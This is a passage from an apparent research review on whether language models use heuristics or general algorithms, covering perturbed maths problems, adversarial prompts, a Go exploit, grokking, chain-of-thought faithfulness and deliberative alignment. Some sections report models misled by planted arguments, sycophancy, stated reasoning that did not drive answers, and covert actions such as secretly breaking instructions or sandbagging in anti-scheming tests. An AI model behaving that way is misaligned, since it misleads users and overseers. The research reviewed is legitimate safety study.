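The fit is close but only suggestive. In another of the paper's tables, the same model scores 29% on the shortest sums and almost zero on longer ones, a steeper fall than a constant error rate per column would produce. Still, one published mistake looks like an error made while following a procedure. The model adds the first column correctly, misreads an entry of the addition table in the second, and carries the wrong symbol into the third.

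The experiment shows that the models' near-perfect addition depends on ordinary digits. We would expect this if the models used a bag of heuristics, but also if they used the Clock algorithm that Kantamneni and Tegmark described. Both mechanisms work on the vectors that a model has learned for numbers, and an arbitrary letter has no place on the helix that the Clock algorithm uses. The fall in accuracy is therefore evidence against a procedure that works in any notation, but it doesn't show which of these two mechanisms the models use for ordinary sums.

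Yan and colleagues also object that models sometimes get A + B right but B + A wrong. Qwen2.5-7B did this in 7,442 of 50,000 pairs, or 15%. But it gets only 83% of sums right, so if its errors on the two orders were unrelated, it would get the first right and the second wrong 0.83 × 0.17 = 14% of the time. The reversals therefore add little to the fact that the model makes many mistakes.

### Searching for the hard versions

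Mondorf and colleagues tested random versions of each template and also searched for versions on which the model's internal state, averaged over its written answer, was far from its state on 200 versions it had solved. They changed one name or number at a time, kept the 16 most distant versions, and repeated the process for 15 rounds.

Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy fell 9.0% from the original problems to the versions explored in this way, compared with 2.2% for random versions. Llama-3.2-3B's fell 17.6%, compared with 9.7% for random versions. Llama-3.1-70B's fell only 2.3% overall, but it solved just 42% of the most distant 5% of versions. A model can therefore look robust on a random sample and still get many versions wrong.

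These drops do not estimate what an ordinary user would encounter. The search also relies on the model's own written answer, and an answer far from the correct ones is usually wrong, so searching for distant answers is close to searching for failures directly. Some versions may also contain harder arithmetic. The team noticed that moderately distant answers tended to contain small calculation errors, while the most distant ones were often badly wrong.

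A training experiment suggests that the failures are not just random slips. Mondorf and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on versions of held-out templates, and it solved 69.3% of them. They then trained it on correct solutions to versions it had failed from other templates. Training on the least distant third of these raised its held-out score to 72.9%, and training on the most distant third raised it to 83.0%. If the failures were random, the choice of third should hardly matter. Harder arithmetic in the most distant third could also explain the difference by giving the model more useful practice.

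The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contest in predicting which problems a model will still solve after such changes. An appendix reports tests of the newest models covered in this section on altered olympiad problems, which are far harder than GSM8K. GPT-5.2 solved one problem in 100% of attempts as written and in 60% after a rewording that was meant to keep its meaning. On another problem, typing errors lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 60% to 30%. On a third, renaming variables or entities lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy from 60% to 20%, and moving the same mathematics to a different setting lowered it to 10%.

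Each of these figures comes from a single problem, which the organisers picked to show that their changes can mislead strong models. The organisers do not state how many attempts they ran or how much written reasoning they allowed. The percentages are all multiples of ten, which would fit ten attempts per version. If there were ten, chance alone would produce a fall as large as Gemini's in nearly one in five comparisons. The examples show that strong models may be sensitive to such changes, but they do not show how often this happens.

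### Misleading text before a simple sum

*Frontier Language Models are not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic* (Freeman, Culp and colleagues, 2023) had earlier tested models on much easier sums. The researchers placed a misleading argument between a one-digit addition and the point where the model had to answer. Another language model wrote the arguments, and the researchers kept those that worked. These arguments misled every model tested, including PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Claude 2. Larger versions of PaLM 2 were not clearly more resistant. Making a model give one particular wrong answer was almost as easy as making it give any wrong answer.

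The voting model describes one of the researchers' tests well. After "2 + 2 = Z", they inserted copies of the false statement "Z = 10" and measured how much more likely the model was to answer 4 than 10, which is effectively the margin. In the original model, the false statements quickly made 10 the likelier answer. After the researchers trained the model to resist such arguments, this took thousands of copies. The training also weakened most of their handwritten attacks, but one, in a philosophical style, still worked. Training for too long made the model worse at other tasks, such as copying digits.

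These failures are weak evidence of how the models add. A model with a perfect adding circuit would fail in the same way if it also tended to agree with whatever the user asserts, which is called *sycophancy*. Freeman and colleagues also link the failures to sycophancy, and they expect that reducing it would make the attacks less effective. Something in the model adds support to the wrong answer, but it need not be an arithmetic heuristic. These models are also several generations old.

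### A blind spot in Go

The clearest case of a systematic weakness behind strong average performance comes from the board game Go. KataGo, a program that plays better than any human, combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a search that looks ahead. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat it. The attacker is weak by ordinary standards, but it wins by steering the game towards a position in which KataGo's connected stones form a ring. KataGo wrongly evaluates the ring as safe while the attacker surrounds and captures it.

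More search did not remove the weakness, since the attacker could still win when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move. An expert player on the research team also learned the method and used it without a computer to beat a range of superhuman Go programs. Unlike random errors, these failures therefore share a pattern that a person can describe and exploit again.

KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training, and these eventually appeared in a few tenths of a percent of the games it played against itself. The new networks defended well against the original attacker, but after more training the attacker won 47% of its games against a KataGo network from May 2023. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested networks that had more than twice as much of this defensive training. Another attacker still won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version,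 again by exploiting rings, and a human expert could repeat the attacks. The two win rates come from different attackers and different amounts of search, so they don't show that KataGo became easier to beat.

Retraining protected KataGo against familiar attacks much better than against new ones, as one would expect if the network learned to handle particular ring positions without learning the principle behind them. But a single general procedure for judging groups, with one error in how it treats rings, could also have produced the original gap. KataGo's search is a general algorithm, yet it gave wrong answers because it relied on the network's judgements, much as column addition gives wrong sums if the addition table has an error. Because KataGo is not a language model, the case illustrates a kind of gap that can exist but doesn't show how common such gaps are in chatbots.

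### From a failure back to its cause

Accuracy can fall after a change for reasons other than heuristics, including that the change altered the question's meaning. For example, a problem may give the capacity of some chairs as two people and later mention that "the rest each had two people". If an automatic edit replaces only the first number, the new question contradicts itself, and the answer marked correct may be wrong. Barker and colleagues built their checks to catch such cases, and only 39% of the GSM8K problems they started from yielded an altered version that passed. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), which applies seven kinds of change at five strengths to the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic, also keeps only altered questions that pass a validity check. Some of the olympiad changes rely on unstated conventions, which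 makes it harder to tell whether a wrong answer comes from a brittle model or an unclear question. The same problem arises in studies that swap harm cues.

Unfamiliar notation is another possible cause. People who understand addition would also be slower and make more mistakes if letters replaced the digits. A language model may have the added problem that its tokenizer splits a string such as "dieh" into pieces that don't match the columns being added. Tests that change the notation therefore partly measure how well the model reads the problem.

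Longer problems also give a model more chances to make mistakes. It may run out of space before it reaches the answer or lose track of an earlier step. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) uses a set-up that could help isolate the effect of length. It builds some versions of the GSM-Symbolic problems with an irrelevant clause that reads like part of the story and others with filler or padding, and has models answer both directly and step by step. If only the story-like clause caused errors, length could not explain them.

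A model may also rely on real features that people don't notice. Freeman and colleagues mention that changes too small for people to see can make an image classifier give a wrong answer. The classifier may be using fine patterns that predict the right label in nearly every ordinary picture, so it fails when an attacker alters them. This failure shows that the model and a person rely on different information. It doesn't show that the model's method is crude, because an elaborate procedure could use those patterns as well as a simple rule could.

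Success on altered problems is equally weak evidence that a model doesn't use heuristics. All three models solved over 96% of the altered MAWPS problems, but a bag of heuristics could do the same if it favored the correct answers by comfortable margins. Changing a name or number often disturbs a model less than removing a whole heuristic, and Llama3-8B still solved most problems after Nikankin and colleagues removed one.

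A failure is better evidence for a heuristic if researchers predict it from a specific rule before they test it. It should also recur on repeated attempts and disappear on control questions that are equally long and difficult but don't trigger the rule. Sasaki and colleagues came close to meeting this standard with their two cues for comparing lengths. The studies of altered mathematics problems mostly lack such predictions. They show that accuracy on a fixed set of questions can overstate reliability, whatever the mechanism. Attacks on safety training, in which people find wordings that lead a model to comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse, also leave the mechanism unclear.

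## Whether scale and longer training turn heuristics into algorithms

Much of the evidence for heuristics comes from small models, many of which had far less training than current ones. Heuristics might be a stage that networks pass through. If so, the brittleness that comes with them should fade as developers train larger models for longer.

The idea that scale and longer training turn heuristics into algorithms covers two claims. One is *replacement*, in which a general algorithm forms during training and replaces whatever the network used before. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue for this in small networks, and *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports it in some language models. The other is *combination*, in which the heuristics stay but become numerous and coordinated enough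 to work like an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues lean towards this view, suggesting that Llama3-70B has a more sophisticated bag of heuristics than older models. Sodium's post also favors it, arguing that networks may consist of nothing but heuristics.

The difference matters for unfamiliar inputs, because only replacement could make a model reliable on cases that its existing rules don't cover.

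### Grokking and the cost of memorising

The best evidence for replacement is *grokking*, in which a network quickly memorises its training examples but solves unseen ones only after much more training on the same examples. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in small transformers that learned modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around to 0 after reaching a limit.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. It was the kind of 113-position network described earlier, which adds by rotation. The waves it uses for this calculation build up before its accuracy on unseen examples improves, so the network changes more gradually inside than its accuracy does.

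Grokking in this experiment depended on *weight decay*, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so that weights stay large only where they reduce errors. Without it, the network memorised its examples and apparently never formed the rotation circuit. Nanda and colleagues write that stronger weight decay brings grokking on sooner. The figures they give with this claim show the opposite (about 3,000 passes through the data at a weight decay of 0.3 and 20,000 at 3.0), so they probably swapped two labels.

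Varma and colleagues explain why weight decay has this effect. A network can fit its training examples with a memorising circuit, which forms quickly, or a generalising one, which forms slowly. They argue that the generalising circuit is more *efficient*, meaning it produces the same logits with smaller weights. Training keeps increasing the right answer's logit while weight decay penalises large weights, so the network gradually shifts from the memorising circuit to the generalising one.

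This implies a critical dataset size, above which a generalising circuit needs less weight than a memorising one. A memorising circuit must store something for each example, so its weights must grow with the training set, while a generalising circuit does the same calculation however many examples there are. If, for illustration, memorising needed 1 unit of weight per example and the algorithm needed 1,000 units in total, the critical size would be 1,000 examples. Making weight decay ten times as strong would multiply the penalty on both circuits by ten, so the critical size would stay the same. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted that the critical size would not depend on the strength of weight decay, provided there is some.

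They also predicted two new effects and then observed them. In *ungrokking*, a network that has learned the algorithm returns to memorising when it trains further on a dataset smaller than the critical size. In *semi-grokking*, a network trained near the critical size improves late and reaches only middling accuracy.

The case for an algorithm replacing heuristics is weaker, however, than the case for it replacing a lookup table, because one heuristic can cover many examples. Once a set of range and modulo rules covers all sums up to 1,000, another million sums in that range require no new rules. The algorithm gains an advantage only when new examples require new rules. Varma and colleagues did not test whether the efficiency argument extends to heuristics, but if it does, variety in the training data should matter more than volume.

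### Larger networks memorise faster

Model size affects whether grokking occurs. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of many widths on half of the possible problems in division modulo a prime number. The smallest networks learned neither the training problems nor the unseen ones. Somewhat larger networks learned both at about the same time. Only still larger networks consistently grokked, memorising the training problems first and generalising later.

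Song and Ye explain this as a race between generalising and memorising. They measured how long each network takes to solve unseen division problems and how long it takes to memorise random answers containing as much information as the division problems. Both times fall as networks grow, but the time to memorise falls more steeply.

A network that can memorise its training set therefore doesn't always do so. By the paper's estimate, a network stores about 0.785 bits per weight. With the prime 113, the training set contains about 43,000 bits, which a network with roughly 55,000 weights could hold. Yet networks somewhat larger than this often still generalised without delay, because memorising would have taken them longer than generalising. Across ten primes, the network size at which memorising and generalising would take equally long had a correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking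 began, although grokking typically began in networks about 32% smaller.

From these trends, they predicted that above a prime of about 168, no network of any size would grok consistently. The boundary was approximate, with five exceptions at 173, 181 and 191. At 199, none of the 19 sizes they tested grokked in all ten runs, but most of these networks still learned division. In 157 of the 190 runs, the network solved unseen problems at least as soon as it solved the training problems. A larger prime provides more training examples, and with enough of them a network tends to generalise before it can memorise them.

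How they measured the delay affects where these boundaries fall. Near the start of the grokking region, the delay was often only one to five passes through the data. They also scored training problems with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, but unseen problems without it. In their tests on random answers, scoring without dropout made memorising look two to fourteen times as fast.

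### Why small models lose rare tasks

Size helps in a different way when a model learns many tasks at once, as language models do. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion weights on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in examples of a comparison task and a modular addition task, written in 100 arbitrary tokens so that the models could not have seen them elsewhere. Each task had 10,000 examples, half of them reserved for testing. The larger models could learn the tasks when examples appeared less often in the text, and only larger models that saw modular addition often enough grokked it.

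The paper's theory assumes a simplified network with room for N features. A feature's value is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much the feature reduces the error on that task. Training keeps the N most valuable features, so a small network uses all its room on common tasks. In simulations with 32 tasks, training ten times longer did not change this.

Forgetting makes the problem worse. When a small model trains on an example of a rare task, its weights change slightly, but updates from ordinary text undo the change before the task appears again. Huang and colleagues measured this in the neurons that matter most for the comparison task, by comparing the direction of the updates from ordinary text with the direction that would improve the task. On a scale where 0 means the two are unrelated, the average was 0.10 in the model with 20 million weights, with wide swings between batches,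 and almost exactly 0 in the model with a billion. Models also learned less from 100 examples every 100 batches than from one example in every batch, although the total was the same.

These experiments explain how a larger model can learn a rule that a smaller one misses, but they don't show that size turns an existing bag of heuristics into an algorithm. Huang and colleagues also point out that showing a model more examples of a task may be a cheaper way to teach the task than building a larger model.

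### Data that favour the shortcut

Longer training can also fail to produce a general rule. *Too Big to Think* (2025) trained a transformer with 10.63 million weights on addition and subtraction for 1.5 million steps. The model got about 98% of problems right on the kinds it had trained on, but 0% on 40 held-out combinations of 5 and 7. These problems were held out more systematically than in most grokking experiments, which leave out problems at random, and this may explain why the model never learned to solve them.

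Sometimes the training data fit more than one rule. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) withheld particular pairs of operations on binary numbers and tested whether a model could still combine them. Accuracy was 88% to 94% on the pairs used in training. On withheld pairs it varied widely, with 73.2% for one pair and 28.2% for another, in which one operation discards the last digit. Even 28.2% is far above the 7.2% achieved by a standard method that interpolates between known examples. But because the operation discards information, an approximate version fits the training data as well as the exact one, so training did not favour the exact one.

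Varied training data can rule out some heuristics. A model that must copy whatever followed a given word earlier in the text can learn to search for that word or to look a fixed distance back. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) finds that varying the distance in training steers a transformer towards searching for the word.

Training on harder examples may lead a model to rely on heuristics instead of an algorithm if it cannot solve those examples properly. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) trained two-layer transformers to decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. A network of this depth can handle graphs in which connected points are at most nine links apart by the shortest route. Training on graphs within this limit encouraged the network to use an algorithm, while including too many graphs beyond it led the network to rely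 on heuristics.

A crude cue can also help a network find the right rule. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) studied Rule 90, a simple system in which a cell turns on if exactly one of its two neighbours is on. Across all possible inputs, neither neighbour alone predicts the result, but small samples contain accidental correlations that fade as the sample grows. When Lee and No deliberately added such correlations to the training data, the network learned to solve unbiased test problems sooner.

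This may explain why more data sometimes slowed learning in their main experiment, where small transformers filled in tables that score how well two five-letter DNA strings match. The transformers reached high accuracy in the fewest training steps with an intermediate number of examples. Multiplication showed no comparable slowdown. So a heuristic may be a useful step towards an algorithm in some tasks, though it is an obstacle in others.

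### What happens in pretrained language models

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether algorithms replaced heuristics during the training of Pythia-6.9B. They examined checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, from step 23,000, the earliest at which they considered its arithmetic good, to the final step, 143,000. The neurons that implement heuristics in the finished model appeared gradually. At each checkpoint, the heuristic neurons shared with the finished model accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution, and the other heuristic neurons became less important over time.

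They also repeated their ablation test at each checkpoint, and switching off 25 relevant heuristic neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero every time. If a separate mechanism had been able to do the sums early in training, the model should have kept some accuracy at the early checkpoints. They conclude that the bag of heuristics grew steadily and did not replace an earlier mechanism.

Their comparison of model sizes also gives no sign that algorithms replace heuristics in larger models. Llama3-70B has nearly nine times as many weights as Llama3-8B, but the two models' ablation results were similar. The larger model was better at multiplication (99% correct, compared with 84%) but worse at division (73%, compared with 92%).

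Neither result settles what happens in today's strongest models. Pythia never learned to add or subtract reliably, so it is a poor model to search for a finished algorithm, and its developers stopped training it after about 300 billion tokens. The Llama comparison covers two models from 2024 on short sums. The smaller model already solved most of them, so the larger one had little to gain from a new method. Ablation also can't rule out that the neurons work together as parts of one algorithm.

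*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* provides the most direct evidence that algorithms can replace heuristics in language models. It followed four OLMo-2 models through pretraining on a task that requires comparing two entities. All four relied briefly on how common each entity is, then on its position in the question. The models with 1 and 7 billion weights stayed at that stage and never learned the task. The 13-billion-weight model switched to comparing the relevant values after about 1 trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-weight model after about 400 billion. Pythia's training ended before 400 billion tokens, though its data and task were different.

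This result shows that a pretrained model can switch from crude cues to the right information. It is weaker evidence that the new method is a general algorithm, because a model can still use rough rules to compare the right values, as Sasaki and colleagues found with lengths. The study behind this result also covers only one family of models and one kind of question.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports a wider shift from memorising to generalising. It argues that after a model has fitted its training data, further training picks out knowledge that several examples share, so the model encodes those examples more economically, which the paper calls "smarter memorization". This description fits a model combining its heuristics at least as well as one replacing them.

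In everyday text, simple heuristics remain important at every stage of training. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) predicted the probabilities that models give to words from three measures: how common the word is, how often it follows the words just before it, and how closely its meaning relates to the context. Together, these explained up to 98% of the variation. But few words in ordinary text require any reasoning, so the figure could be nearly as high even for a model that uses a general algorithm whenever one is needed.

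### Networks that keep both

A network can also learn a rule and still memorise exceptions to it. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer on four-digit additions, 5% of which were labelled with wrong answers. By step 4,000, it gave the correct sum on nearly all the mislabelled problems, although it had never seen those sums. It started to memorise the wrong answers only after step 5,000, the reverse of the order in grokking.

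Even then, the model kept computing the correct sums. When the researchers read off the first digit of its answer to the mislabelled problems at layer 2, the digit was correct about 50% of the time and matched the memorised error about 10% of the time. At layer 3, it was correct about 0% of the time and matched the error about 100% of the time. The model had stored the errors through "outlier heuristics", the paper's term for small shifts in neurons that otherwise help with addition.

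The researchers also found that memorisation built on the reasoning circuit in questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The model has to work out who the mentor is to answer correctly, but not to repeat a wrong answer it has memorised. Yet when they removed the mentor's identity from the model's internal state, the model also became worse at giving the memorised answers.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, went much further and made up to 80% of the training answers wrong. Their two-layer networks, which learned addition modulo 113, fitted the errors and did badly on unseen problems. When the researchers kept only the strongest wave in each neuron, the networks solved almost every unseen problem. The original networks had learned the rule, but the parts that stored the errors had hidden it. Keeping or removing whole neurons worked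 less well, because the same neurons carried both the rule and the errors.

With suitable training settings, wider networks in these experiments generalised better once they were large enough to fit all the errors. Scale can therefore strengthen a general algorithm without removing the mechanisms that compete with it, so finding an algorithm in a larger model would not show that the model's heuristics had become harmless.

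### Whether judgements about harm could follow

These experiments all used tasks with clear right answers, so extending their results to judgements about harm is an argument rather than a finding. Training could lead models to judge harm with an algorithm, as it did for modular addition, only under conditions that are harder to meet.

First, a compact correct rule would have to exist. A few sine waves are enough to add numbers modulo 113, but nobody has written down a comparable formula for harm. The principle "do not help people injure others" is short, but applying it to a question about chemicals requires knowing chemistry, what is easy to obtain, and what the person probably intends. A model might learn a general procedure for finding such facts, like the one Prakash and colleagues found for beliefs in stories, and still weigh the facts with heuristics.

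The training data would also have to separate harm from the cues that usually accompany it. If 99 of every 100 training requests containing an alarming word are harmful, a rule that treats the word as a sign of harm is right on 99% of them, and the exceptions amount to a rare task. The results of Huang and colleagues suggest that larger models would retain such exceptions better, and that adding more of them to the training data might help smaller models too. If ungrokking occurs outside small networks, further training on a narrow set of obvious cases could undo the gain.

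Finally, the training signal would have to favour the correct rule over the cue. If the people or models that grade answers react to alarming words themselves, the cue will match their grades better than the correct rule does, and longer training will reinforce the model's reliance on the cue. Liu and Lu's networks learned the right rule even though most of their training answers were wrong, but those errors were random. Graders who share a bias would push the model towards the same wrong rule.

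However, safety training starts with a model that has already learned a great deal about harm from ordinary text, so it may only need to connect that knowledge to the decision to refuse. In the managers' dilemmas studied by Simhi and colleagues, all the models identified the more harmful option but some chose it anyway, which suggests that models can have the knowledge without the connection. Making the connection could take far less training than learning a rule from nothing. Researchers could test this by adding requests in which the cue doesn't match the harm, at controlled frequencies and in models of several sizes, much as Huang and colleagues did with their artificial tasks.

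## Reasoning written out step by step

A model can write intermediate steps before it answers, instead of producing the answer in a single pass through its layers. This *written reasoning*, also called chain of thought, can let a model follow a general procedure even if narrow rules produce each step.

A model that adds 4,786 and 2,548 column by column only has to work out 6 + 8 = 14, 8 + 4 + 1 = 13, 7 + 5 + 1 = 13 and 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. A bag of heuristics can handle sums this small, and they stay this small however long the numbers are. The carries remain in the text, so the model can reread them and correct a mistake.

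Writing out steps lets a model compute more than it can in a single pass, as Pan and colleagues explain in their survey. The number of layers limits the steps in one pass, but each new token starts another pass, which can use everything the model has written so far. Researchers have found attention heads that attend to the latest written result, such as "Step 4" when the model is about to write "Step 5".

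### How errors add up

A long procedure needs very reliable steps. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that all succeed is pⁿ. For 100 steps, that chance is about 37% when p is 99% and about 90% when p is 99.9%.

Checking each step can make long reasoning more reliable. If the model reviews every step and corrects nine errors in ten, the error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of completing all 100 steps without an error rises from 37% to 90%. A calculator also helps. If it does 60 of the 100 steps perfectly, the model gets all of the other 40 right about 67% of the time, although it still has to enter the correct numbers.

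The formula fails when errors are correlated. Suppose the model misreads something in half of all problems, and has a 2% error rate per step on those and no errors on the rest. The average error rate is still 1%, but the model now solves 57% of the problems instead of 37%. The remaining failures are harder to remove, because a second attempt fails on the same kind of problem and a check by the same model may repeat the misreading.

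Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, report that the independent-errors formula fits real models badly on long, repetitive tasks. They propose that attention is slightly imprecise, so each irrelevant token adds a little error. When the tokens resemble each other, these errors tend to push in the same direction. The model writes a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold.

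Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and the number q of directions in which the error can plausibly point. For q = 2 it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r · c²)),

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this curve with independent errors of 1% per step, with r chosen so that the two agree at length 100.

| Length | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
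|---|---|---|
| 25 | 78% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 61% | 84% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 200 | 13% | 11% |

Accumulating errors barely reduce accuracy on short tasks but reduce it sharply on longer ones. A tester who saw only the first and last rows might conclude that the model has a sound method for short tasks and none for long ones, even though it uses the same method at every length.

Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on eight tasks, with about 200,000 prompts. The formula fitted most of the results closely, deviated systematically in some cases, and failed completely in one. A version in which errors accumulate without correlation fitted about as well, but needed values of q that are harder to interpret. The results are therefore good evidence that errors build up gradually, but weaker evidence for why they do. Raju and Netrapalli also found some signs that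 models switch between methods when doing arithmetic.

### Puzzles that grow until models fail

A public dispute began in June 2025 over whether a steep fall in accuracy means a failure of reasoning. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested *reasoning models*, which developers train to write at length before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks take 31 moves, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023.

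The reasoning models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They beat the ordinary versions of the same models on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero as the puzzles grew. On Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at 7 or 8 disks. Near that point the reasoning models wrote less, although they were well below their length limit. Their accuracy didn't improve when the prompt gave them the solution procedure. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

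In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment mostly written by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the tests. One model's output had stopped partway through a Hanoi solution, with a note that this was to keep the answer short. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the original scoring counted these cases as failures.

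Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. But there were few trials, and writing a well-known program shows that a model can state the procedure without showing that it can carry out the steps itself.

The limit on output length doesn't explain the Hanoi results. Lawsen himself estimated that 64,000 tokens are enough to list the moves of a 12-disk solution. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the largest Hanoi puzzles. They pointed out that models usually made their first mistake around move 40 of the 8-disk puzzle, and that most models failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

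In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times per setting. They asked for the Hanoi moves a few at a time to keep each answer short, but the model still began to fail at about 8 disks. The River Crossing results show that a puzzle's size is a poor measure of its difficulty. The model reliably solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs when the boat held four, and had most trouble with four or five pairs when the boat held three, where few sequences of moves work.

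A small, constant error rate can produce much of the Hanoi collapse. Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a model that gets each move right 99.73% of the time solves 92% of 5-disk puzzles, half of 8-disk puzzles and 6% of 10-disk puzzles. This would also explain why giving the models the procedure didn't help, since they would already have the method but fail to execute it. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper that uses nine adjustable puzzles, likewise attributes the Hanoi collapse to local errors that compound.

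Some results don't fit a constant error rate. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12. It solved the 31-move Hanoi puzzle almost every time but failed the 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If so, the models did better on familiar cases, as GPT-4 did on the most common shift cipher, which points to something narrower than a general procedure with occasional errors.

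*LEAD* (2026) uses a set-up that could separate faulty steps from the effects of a long text. It gives the model the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and compares two ways of carrying it out. In one, the model sees all earlier work. In the other, it sees only the current position and makes a single move. If error builds up over the text, as Raju and Netrapalli propose, the isolated moves should be more accurate.

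The models in the original dispute date from 2025, and their developers have released several generations since, so the failures at 8 disks are not a limit on current models. Cutting the error rate per move from 0.27% to 0.027% would raise the puzzle size a model solves half the time from 8 disks to about 11. A model that can run its own code doesn't need to write out the moves. Neither improvement would show that the model had acquired a new way of reasoning.

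### What training changes in the written steps

A model could become better at long calculations because its internal rules improve or because it writes more useful steps. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) tried to separate these two causes in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, whose developers published a copy after each stage of its later training. The model first imitated worked answers, then learned from preferences between answers, and finally earned rewards for answers that a program could verify.

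Dalton gave each copy two-, four- and six-digit addition problems. On problems that a copy finished both with and without written reasoning, only the final copy did significantly better with the reasoning, by 6.2 percentage points. Its gain was not significantly different from the first copy's.

Dalton's clearest result came from having each copy answer after reading steps that another copy had written. All three did about equally well with the same steps, and all three did best with steps from the final copy. This training seems to have improved how well the model writes steps more than how well it uses them. The final copy's steps may also have contained the right answer more often, in which case the other copies could have just repeated it.

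The model's internals had changed much less. Simple classifiers could read the carries from the activations of the first and final copies about equally well, but Dalton could not reliably use those activations to control the sum. In 64 pairs of problems, one method was meant to switch a carry so that exactly one digit of the answer would change. It produced the intended answer in 1.6% of cases for the first copy and 12.5% for the final one. Activation patching never produced the intended answer. The carries may be spread across the network in a form these methods miss, so the failures don't show that the model lacks an addition algorithm.

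These results come from one small model. Its final copy sometimes never stopped writing when given six-digit sums, and Dalton left unfinished answers out of most of the analysis. The model's procedure could still be unreliable in use, even if it is sound when it finishes.

### Whether the steps produce the answer

Dalton also tested whether the model uses its written reasoning, by blocking its access to chosen parts. Hiding the line that applied a carry did little more damage than hiding a random line. When Dalton also hid the line before it, where the model had usually worked out the carry, the model changed that digit in its final copy more often than when two random lines were hidden. The model could apparently recover a carry from either line. It also made other mistakes and sometimes failed to stop, so losing the carry may not be the only cause of the changed digits.

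Other evidence is mixed on how much the words themselves matter. In work that Pan and colleagues review, models solved some hard problems after writing only meaningless dots, which suggests that the extra passes can matter more than the words. But in the shift-cipher study, GPT-4 benefited only when it wrote the actual letters. The words probably matter most when a later step needs a specific result that the model can't easily recompute.

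Models can also write reasons that did not affect their answer. Researchers have changed models' answers by reordering the options in a multiple-choice question or by planting a hint, and the models often gave plausible reasons without mentioning the order or the hint. Pan and colleagues also describe models that correct an error internally but leave it in the text. In one study they cite, a model tried to answer directly from the question while it worked through the steps.

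When a model judges harm, a reader can't assume that sound written reasoning led to a safe answer. Hu and colleagues, for example, found mismatches between safety reasoning and answers. Written steps may also help less with these judgements than with mathematics and symbolic logic. The survey's comparison across 20 benchmarks found large gains from written reasoning mainly in those two areas, and much smaller or even negative effects elsewhere.

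### Teaching a model to apply written rules

Developers have nonetheless tried to make safety judgements more like a procedure. In *deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, a model learns the text of safety rules and practises applying them. Developers give a model a request and the relevant rules, and it writes reasoning that refers to the rules before it answers. A second model grades the results. The developers then train on the good examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so the model must recall them. Later, they reward answers that a grader with access to the rules approves.

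A model trained this way could handle the teenager's film request in small steps. It would recall the rule about minors, note the user's age, list some films, and remove those with adult ratings. Each step is easier than making the whole judgement at once, and the same routine would work for books or games.

The most demanding test of how far such training carries over is *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published in September 2025 by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception. The researchers trained models on rules against *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking instructions or deliberately doing badly on a test. They ran 26 evaluations unlike the training examples, using more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions in OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%.

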